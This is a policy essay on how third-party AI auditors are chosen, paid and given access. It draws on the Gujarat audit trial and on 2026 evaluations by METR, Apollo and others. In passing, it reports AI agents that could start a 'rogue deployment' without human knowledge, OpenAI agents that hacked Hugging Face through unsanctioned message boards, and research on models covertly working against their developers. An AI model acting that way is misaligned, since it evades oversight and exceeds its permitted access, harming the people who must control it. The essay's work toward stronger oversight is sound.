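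Anthropic defends the arrangement largely on the grounds that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. It acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

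A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture fails that test, assuming the joint business group is significant to either company.

The five sets of rules would treat the case differently if they applied to it. The SEC's are the clearest because they ban direct business relationships between auditor and client, other than ordinary professional services and purchases. A joint business group is the sort of partnership they are meant to prevent. California would have to decide whether the partnership "would reasonably be expected to impair" Accenture's objectivity, and a finding that it would not seems hard to justify. In Illinois, the answer might depend on whether sharing in a joint business counts as a financial interest in the other company. The EU's 12-month ban may not cover the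 partnership if the group serves outside customers, since Accenture would then be working with Anthropic rather than for it. In that case, only the general ban on conflicts would apply.

The revenue test would not detect this conflict either. Accenture's revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so even $700 million from Anthropic would be only about 1 per cent. But the people who run the joint group may depend on Anthropic for most of their business, and they work for the same company as the evaluators. IESBA tells firms to also consider how much a single office or partner depends on a client. For Accenture, the useful figures would be Anthropic's share of Faculty's revenue and of the joint group's.

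Faculty's staff may still do good work and report what they find, and Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping their pay and promotion separate from the joint group's results. But Accenture would still lack independence in appearance, because an outsider would have good reason to doubt an evaluator whose parent company profits when more businesses buy the product. Anthropic would do better to give the leading role to a firm without such a partnership and bring in Faculty for extra expertise.

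### METR and free access

METR, a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI models can do on their own, accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier AI. But companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it model access and tokens, the units of text by which developers usually charge for use. METR uses these for evaluations, research and engineering.

Free tokens from a developer can create a conflict of interest when an evaluator uses them for more than testing that developer's model. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator tokens worth $200,000, and the evaluator uses $150,000 worth to test the developer's model and the rest for its own research. The first use resembles a carmaker supplying a car for a crash test, while the second is more like letting the tester keep another car. An evaluator can avoid the problem by buying the tokens for its general research, or at least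 publish how much it received and what it used them for.

Access to models is harder to replace than tokens. If METR lost all its token grants, it could raise money to buy more tokens, but it could not examine an unreleased model if the developer refused. METR lists 22 risk assessments and labels 19 of them as partnerships. The other three had no company involvement, and all cover DeepSeek or Qwen models that anyone can download.

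METR also advises developers on their safety policies and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. General advice about setting danger thresholds would probably do little harm to its independence. If METR had drafted a company's thresholds and later judged whether they were sensible, it would be reviewing its own work. California would bar such an audit, and the EU would require an auditor that had consulted on internal controls to wait at least 12 months before auditing.

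METR has a much stronger claim to independence than Accenture if only money is considered. But an ordinary revenue test would record zero fees for METR and miss its dependence on access from the vendor. The agency should therefore ask candidates what they receive in kind from the vendor and what they could not do without it.

### Whether strict rules leave too few auditors

James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, argue in The Korea Times that Illinois has required audits from a profession that does not yet exist. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a set of controls, but have not built expertise in frontier models into their methods. Specialist laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and do not usually certify compliance. Many also have research relationships with developers, which the Malackowskis describe as the one arrangement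 the Illinois law forbids.

They are right about the shortage of skills, though their own company could gain from demand for a new profession. They overstate the law, since Illinois forbids a financial interest and a research relationship does not always involve one. Two teams may publish a paper together without exchanging money. Free tokens are a harder case because tokens have a price, and the state should say whether they count as a financial interest.

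Some conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool of auditors more than others. A ban on success fees excludes nobody who is willing to work for a fixed price, and a ban on shares excludes people only until they sell. Waiting periods exclude more people, but how many depends heavily on the wording. Suppose a testing firm has 20 specialists, six of whom left the vendor in the past year, and two of those six worked on the model under audit. A rule against all recent employees would leave 14 people for the job, while California's narrower rule would exclude only the two who worked on the model, leaving 18.

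Illinois requires audits only from the small number of developers that pass its revenue and computing thresholds, so by 2028 it needs a few capable audit teams rather than a national profession. California has a larger task because its register could cover audits under many state laws. The state has made joining easier for licensed accountants, who meet its independence standards if they follow their own profession's rules.

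The European Commission allows several organisations to carry out an audit together and pool their expertise, provided that each one, including any subcontractor, is independent. For the benefits agency, an accounting firm could check the appeals process and the records while a testing laboratory examined the model. Brundage and colleagues support the same approach where no single auditor has all the necessary skills.

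Pooling will not help if everyone who understands some part of the model has ties to the vendor. In that case, the agency could let those experts explain the system and suggest tests, as long as someone else chose the tests, ran them and wrote the conclusions. If no independent auditor can examine that part even with their help, the report should list it as unexamined. AB 1405 already requires auditors to describe such gaps. The agency could keep caseworkers on the affected applications until it found an independent auditor who could examine that part.

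## Deciding who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient when the organisation it audits decides whether to hire it again, even if the auditor owns no shares in the vendor, sells it no consulting and employs none of its former staff. If the benefits agency's programme director picks the auditor each year, a firm that fails the model this year may not get the job next year. This can influence the firm without anyone threatening it. The firm can also be lenient without lying, by calling a doubtful result acceptable, putting a bad one in an appendix, or skipping a test that would probably go badly.

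AI evaluators already describe this pressure. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that evaluators told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reported. METR charges nothing for its risk assessments but still needs developers to give it access, so a reform that changed only who pays would solve only part of the problem.

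*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The highest grade goes to auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited party and have enforceable rights of access. Most outside audits of algorithms are one grade lower because the audited party pays. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) predict that auditors selected by the client will be lenient in order to be selected again, while those appointed by a public body will have to win reappointment on quality. This prediction comes from the literature on auditing, and the best test of it comes from factories in western India.

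### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards that AI laws are only now introducing. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, a much stricter limit than the EU's ten years for online platforms. But each factory still chose and paid its own auditor.

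Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit by a private firm, and randomly put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

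- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

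Plants under the old rules reported paying auditors 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit for particles in chimney gas, while the back-checks showed that 59 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

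The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms (15 of the 34 in the second year) worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Better firms joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the result. Some false reporting remained. For particles, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

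Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This finding is less certain than the one about false reports. Most of the difference came from water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also enlarged the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11, although they believe those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

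The dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up, probably because the regulator punished large violations more harshly. It took its harshest steps, warning of closure or cutting off the power, in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit. More honest reports might have changed very little if nobody had acted on them.

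Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of it and the sample was too small to split further. The parts also depend on one another. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can shop for a lenient one. If the fee rises but nobody checks the work, the auditor can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. Random assignment is little use if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered by itself, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so other changes between the years could explain the jump.

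### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The trial's findings apply best to tests that two laboratories should be able to repeat with the same result. If the benefits agency's auditor reports that the model got 190 of 10,000 known cases wrong, a second firm can run the same cases and count the errors. A claim that a frontier model cannot help someone build a weapon is harder to back-check because the answer depends on how skilfully the testers try. Two honest teams may disagree, so there would be no agreed figure on which to base an accuracy bonus.

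Gujarat also had 42 active audit firms in the trial's first year, far more than could competently audit a frontier developer. A random draw from only three firms offers less protection, especially if they all hope to work for the same few companies. A pollution auditor could do the job in three days on site, whereas an AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this. They also warn that the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors if the trial had lasted longer than two years.

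Credit ratings are closer to AI in these respects. A few agencies give expert opinions on complicated products, and the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Another 2011 study, by Griffin and Tang, found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

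As Duflo and colleagues summarise them, these studies show the direction of the bias but not its size. Companies were also not assigned to agencies at random. An agency paid by issuers may learn things from them that an investor-paid agency does not know, which could explain some of the difference in ratings. It explains less well why the difference grew with the amount of business at stake. For AI, the ratings evidence mainly weakens the argument that a small market of expert firms with reputations to protect will police itself.

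When the benefits agency pays for an audit of the vendor's model, it is like an investor, because it wants to know about defects before it relies on the product. But when it pays the same auditor to examine how it handles appeals, it is like an issuer paying for its own rating. The auditor might therefore be more frank about the vendor's failings than about the agency's.

### Five ways to appoint and pay an auditor

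| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What could still bias the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | The audited organisation | The audited organisation | Wanting the client to hire it again |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers, unless the client keeps the choice | Companies, governments or both | Wanting to please whoever runs the fund |
| State assignment | State officials, perhaps by lot | Usually the audited organisation, at a set fee | Political pressure on the officials |
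| Philanthropy | The evaluator, if the developer lets it in | Donors | Dependence on access, and donors' views |
| Insurance | The insurer | The audited organisation, through its premium | The insurer's indifference to harm it will not pay for |

Having the client pay is the simplest arrangement and makes each company bear the cost of its own audit, but it failed in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that AI companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

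Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio, although it is paying Accenture directly. With a pool, an evaluator's fee no longer depends on a single client, but someone has to decide which evaluators get the money. If the largest developers make up the fund's board, an evaluator that offends one of them may have to worry about losing the support of all of them. A pool that lets each developer pick its own evaluator would have the same problem that random assignment fixed in Gujarat.

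If the state assigns auditors, companies can't choose their own, but they could still lobby the officials who make the assignments. Drawing lots among qualified firms is therefore safer than relying on officials' judgement. Stein and colleagues note that public tendering is inflexible, which is a drawback when a developer releases models every few months. They would have public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of advanced models and leave audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this.

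Philanthropic money lets an evaluator work without developers' fees, as METR does. But donors can stop giving, and an evaluator whose donors are convinced that AI is dangerous may find it awkward to report that a model is safe. Donors also cannot require a developer to give the evaluator access. Philanthropy therefore suits research and tests of publicly available models better than a recurring audit that the public depends on.

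Insurance is the most ambitious alternative. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay also on the website of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then lose their own money if they underestimated the risk. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and a lenient evaluator puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 1 per cent when it is really 2 per cent. The insurer would expect to pay $10 million a year in claims when it should expect to pay $20 million, so it has a financial reason to find a stricter evaluator.

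That reason disappears when someone else bears the harm. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the insurer would lose $1 billion and the victims would bear much of the rest. An insurer also loses nothing when people are harmed but never claim, so insurance is a poor check on the benefits model. It fits frontier developers better, as long as their accidents are visible, the policy limits are high, and insurers are willing to offer the cover. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle insurers' pending requests about excluding AI risks, and to require explicit cover from frontier companies that sell to government.

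### What California has chosen so far

California's SB 813 kept the client-pays arrangement. The law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. The company they assess may pay them at reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. They must be free of the company's control, and the state must set up procedures for suspending or removing them, including for conflicts of interest.

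The law does not require any developer or deployer to have an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive. A company may still want one to show a court or a customer. The ban on success fees does not stop a company that dislikes a report from paying for it in full and choosing another organisation next time.

Verifiers could also compete by offering the easiest standard. An earlier draft of the law, which a California Assembly committee analysed, would have had a state commission write a minimum standard and a more demanding one. The enacted law gives the agency the looser task of identifying standards, with help from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Governor Newsom's executive order moved the agency's deadline for publishing its criteria for verifiers from 2028 to 1 May 2027, according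 to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

Newsom's expert panel would go much further. Its recommendations, which he released on 18 November 2026, would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and gain the power to order emergency shutdowns, Random Length News reported. The panel also wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill, according to CalMatters. It is more cautious about appointment, recommending that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors.

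In Gujarat, the state already certified auditors and could strike them off, but most of the false reports came from firms that the plants had chosen. If California makes audits compulsory but lets developers choose their auditors, it will create a larger market with the same weakness. The recommendation to assign auditors may therefore be the most important, although it has the weakest wording. None of the recommendations is law yet, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

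### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who sat on the panel, has long argued for "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, has turned a similar proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. Supporters of these schemes argue, in AI Frontiers' summary, that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that any rules they fix in advance will become outdated. They add that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition should push them to improve their tests.

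The idea has spread beyond California. A bill in the US House, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

An AI Frontiers essay objects that under these schemes developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. It reports that an earlier bill, SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, failed. A version without the shield became law in September. Removing the shield weakens the objection a little, because a lenient certificate is now worth less to the developer, but the developer still selects the verifier.

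Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI audits to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The government had certified these agencies, just as it would license AI verifiers. An agency that refused would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for a bad rating was years away and too small to threaten the firm.

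Supporters can reply that an AI licence would be easier to lose, but a state can revoke a licence only after it learns that the verifier was wrong. With the benefits model, a few months of appeals could reveal the error, but an error about a rare catastrophe might come to light only when the catastrophe happens. Scholl points out that Hadfield's version, which she developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic, would let private regulators impose meaningful penalties on developers, while Fathom's would leave them little to do except withdraw certification and lose the client.

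Scholl also argues that assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around but destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. Auditors in Gujarat could not compete for clients under the new rules, but in the second year they competed for bonuses based on accuracy. A state could preserve competition in a similar way by giving more assignments to verifiers whose findings hold up under re-testing. Verifiers would still have a reason to invent better tests, but they would have to satisfy the state instead of developers.

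State assignment of auditors works only if the state can tell a good audit from a bad one, and much of the case for private verifiers is that the state lacks that skill. But checking a sample of tests takes less expertise and fewer people than running all of them. Hadfield's own panel raised assignment as an option, so it is evidently compatible with licensing private verifiers. The better design for AI is to license private firms but not let the company under audit choose which one audits it.

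### How likely discovery must be to deter a lenient report

The invented audit firm described earlier has revenue of $5 million, including $0.4 million from auditing one client. Suppose a lenient report would secure another year of that audit, but the firm would lose its entire business if anyone discovered the leniency. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the expected loss is *p* × $5 million. Leniency becomes unprofitable when this exceeds $0.4 million, which happens when *p* is more than 0.4 ÷ 5, or 8 per cent.

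The figure is very sensitive to what the firm stands to gain and lose:

| Assumption | Gain | Loss if discovered | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more year of the audit | $0.4 million | $5 million | More than 8% |
| One more year of the audit and the client's $1.1 million of consulting | $1.5 million | $5 million | More than 30% |
| Five more years of the audit | $2 million | $5 million | More than 40% |
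| One more year of the audit, but discovery brings only a modest fine | $0.4 million | $0.745 million | More than 54% |

The last row uses the fine that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, had to pay. Scholl calls that fine insubstantial. If clients stay with a disgraced auditor, even a 50% chance of discovery is not enough to deter misconduct.

This calculation treats revenue as profit and assumes that leniency guarantees renewal. If leniency only raised the chance of renewal from 50 to 75 per cent, the gain would be $0.1 million and a 2 per cent chance of discovery would be enough. The calculation also ignores delay, and a partner who expects to retire before anyone finds out may not care what happens to the firm. Discovery requires proof that the auditor deliberately made the report too favourable, which is much harder to get than proof that the report was wrong.

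The sum also leaves out conscience. Most auditors would presumably refuse to falsify a finding at any price, but Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A penalty will not deter someone who does not realise they are being lenient. Finally, the sum counts only the auditor's losses, so it is the same whether the lenient report hides a clerical error or 400 extra wrong decisions a month.

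Back-checks can raise the chance of discovery. Gujarat's covered 20 per cent of readings, and sampling readings instead of whole audits makes repeated misreporting more likely to be caught. If the benefits agency re-examined one audit in five, an auditor would have a 20 per cent chance of being checked, however many tests it had misreported. If the agency instead repeated one test in five within every audit, an auditor who misreported three tests would have about a 49 per cent chance of having at least one of them repeated.

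Removing what the auditor could gain by pleasing the director or the vendor is safer still. The agency could move the appointment from the programme director to an internal oversight office with its own budget. That office would list the firms that pass the conflict tests, draw one by lot and appoint it for a single three-year term. The firm would have time to learn the system and no renewal to protect. The vendor and the director could object to the firm only by showing a conflict of interest. The office should estimate the cost of the tests before setting the fee, because a bid well below that cost suggests that the bidder does not intend to run them all.

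The oversight office still answers to the agency head, so it would be better if another agency drew the lots. If only two firms qualify, drawing lots adds little, and most of the protection comes from limiting the auditor to a single term. Even with that limit, a firm may go easy on this agency to impress others that might hire it. One agency cannot fix that, which is the best argument for having a state assign auditors across the market.

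## Writing the terms of access and publication

A badly written contract can stop an auditor from finding a problem or reporting one, even if the auditor has a single three-year term and so no renewal to protect. If the vendor chooses which test results the benefits agency's auditor sees, the auditor may never learn that the model misreads irregular earnings. Even an auditor that finds the error may be unable to tell anyone if the vendor must approve its report.

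The agency should settle the seven clauses below before the audit begins, because once there is a bad result, the vendor and the programme director will know which wording would keep it secret. In the table, "the company" means whoever is being audited, which may be the vendor or the agency itself.

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company lists the questions | The auditor sets the questions and can follow a problem into new areas | The report is accurate but misses the main fault |
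| Access | Selected documents and approved staff | The same systems as the company's own safety staff, and private interviews | The auditor learns late, or never, that data are missing |
| Personnel | The company approves each auditor | The company can object only on stated grounds | The most awkward expert is not on the team |
| Methods and conclusions | The company approves the report | The company can correct facts and the auditor decides the rest | Softer wording that nobody can trace |
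| Redaction | The company removes anything "confidential" | The company can remove only listed kinds of information, and the report marks each removal | A conclusion loses its evidence, or disappears |
| Withdrawal | The company can leave without anyone knowing | The auditor names a company that leaves and gives its stated reason | Companies with bad results vanish from the report |
| Retaliation | No protection | No loss of access, lawsuit or discipline for honest work | Staff stop talking to the auditor |

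### Four engagements in 2026

AI developers and outside evaluators tried several versions of these clauses during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered the AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against security measures. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

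In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chemical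 and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's job is closer to extra staffing than to an audit, though it will publish some findings.

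| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Rogue agents inside four companies | How the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated | Risks, incidents and safety practices | One selected topic per assessor |
| Access to staff | Companies supplied information | OpenAI arranged conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Mostly people whom OpenAI has approved |
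| Company approval of the report | None for the public report | Redactions, plus edits after OpenAI's feedback | None | Varies; OpenAI can request redactions from Apollo |
| What the evaluator can disclose about redactions | Anything; METR chose to note only those highly relevant to its conclusions | A statement on whether important material was missing | That it disagrees with a redaction, and why | Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

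### Scope

A narrow scope is often sensible. Three people with a few days at OpenAI could not have examined everything about the Hugging Face attack. In a post about the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

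The report can therefore show how the agents cooperated, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. Greenblatt lists the exclusions, so a careful reader will not take the report as a verdict on the safeguards, but someone who knows only that "independent investigators examined the incident" might.

A narrow scope can hide a serious fault in the benefits model. Suppose self-employed people make 4,000 of the 40,000 monthly applications, and the model gets 9 per cent of those applications wrong but only 1 per cent of the rest. That is 360 wrong decisions in each group. An audit that left out the self-employed would miss half the errors and correctly report an error rate of 1 per cent. Even the overall rate, 1.8 per cent, would be under the agency's 2 per cent cap.

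OpenAI's November agreement with METR is a compromise in which OpenAI chose the training run and METR sets its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's terms at Anthropic do cover safety practices.

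The benefits agency should define the audit's scope by the harm it wants to prevent, so that the scope covers wrong decisions and whatever causes them. The auditor could then move from test results to training data or appeals without asking permission, as long as it stayed within budget. If the agency or the vendor refused access to an area, the auditor would name that area in its report.

### Access to systems and staff

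The Hugging Face investigators were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, Reuters reported. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have had to publish on incomplete records or not at all. A contract should give the auditor extra time automatically when the company supplies data late.

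OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts. To read them all in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to finish about 72 a day. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as quoted by Mother Jones, whose owner is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators could not run it to test how it would behave in different circumstances.

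METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's terms come closer to this than OpenAI's, though customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Investigators also need enough time to use their access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that anything they have no time to read will go unreviewed. They cannot review everything, but they can learn a lot from a sample if they choose it themselves.

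Conversations with staff are harder to replace with documents. A file may contain the results of every test the company ran, but only an engineer is likely to mention the test that the team dropped for lack of time. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that, under OpenAI's November agreements, assessors have no access to the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee would therefore have to let OpenAI know that they had a concern, and perhaps what it was, before discussing it with Apollo.

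OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Letting assessors ask is better than holding them to a fixed list, but it still falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Apollo also cannot publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But OpenAI holds most of the records Apollo would need to establish anything independently. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

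An auditor's right to interview staff should come with a right to the records that would confirm or refute what they say. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency tells the auditor that colleagues approve whatever the model recommends without reading the file. The agency's managers might honestly deny it. The auditor could settle the matter with the computer logs, because a caseworker who approves 60 refusals in ten minutes is not reading the files.

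### Choosing the auditors' staff

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which of its own staff they speak to. OpenAI has some reason to vet assessors, because someone who works inside one developer could later carry its secrets to a rival. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that measures under discussion in the autumn included barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, and having company employees observe the evaluators at work.

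The first measure is reasonable if it applies to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose one of the few bodies able to spot a problem common to both. A company observer does more damage, because few engineers would describe a safety failure frankly in front of one.

Observation would also let the company see the tests. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating proprietary AI systems, argues that evaluators need privacy as much as model owners do, and that without it outsiders cannot fully trust the evaluators' independence or results. If the benefits vendor could see the auditor's test cases in advance, it could correct how its system handles those cases without fixing the general fault.

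The company should be able to reject an individual auditor, in writing, for a conflict of interest, a failed security check or a recent job at a competitor. The audit firm would then choose the replacement. Past criticism should not be a ground for rejection, because the company could then exclude a statistician who had published a paper on the errors of its last model.

### Who controls the conclusions

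In May 2026, METR published the Frontier Risk Report without giving OpenAI, or any other participant, the right to approve it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the next month, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before METR could publish it. OpenAI had asked METR (2025) for a similar right over an earlier review of OpenAI's methods for testing an open model. An evaluator that may publish without approval in one engagement may not keep that right in the next, so each contract needs its own publication clause.

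Who approves the text also matters, because a security engineer can judge whether a paragraph would help an attacker, while a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. By 8 October, according to another account, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators were moving in the evaluators' favour.

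Both companies disputed parts of this account in their replies to Reuters. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, as it normally does, not to approve the full text of reports. It said evaluators could disclose whether major redactions had occurred. Reuters had also seen a contract, of a kind already in use, that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

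The sources were anonymous, and negotiators often drop their opening demands. But Anthropic's published terms confirm part of the account, since evaluators in its lowest tier need approval. Anthropic says this is because new evaluators are still learning how its models operate. That justifies letting the company correct mistakes, but not giving it a veto, because new evaluators are also the least able to resist pressure. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review. A fixed date would be better, and until then each report should state that Anthropic approved it.

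Evaluators can criticise companies they depend on. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence.

Evaluators hold back even when companies have no veto. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Avoiding comparisons is more of a concern than dropping weak claims, which any careful author might do, because a government deciding whose model to buy would want to know which company had the worst safeguards.

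Wijk and colleagues describe similar restraint. They stand by their findings, but they changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. Because Wijk and colleagues disclosed this, readers can make some allowance for it, but they cannot see what the report would otherwise have contained.

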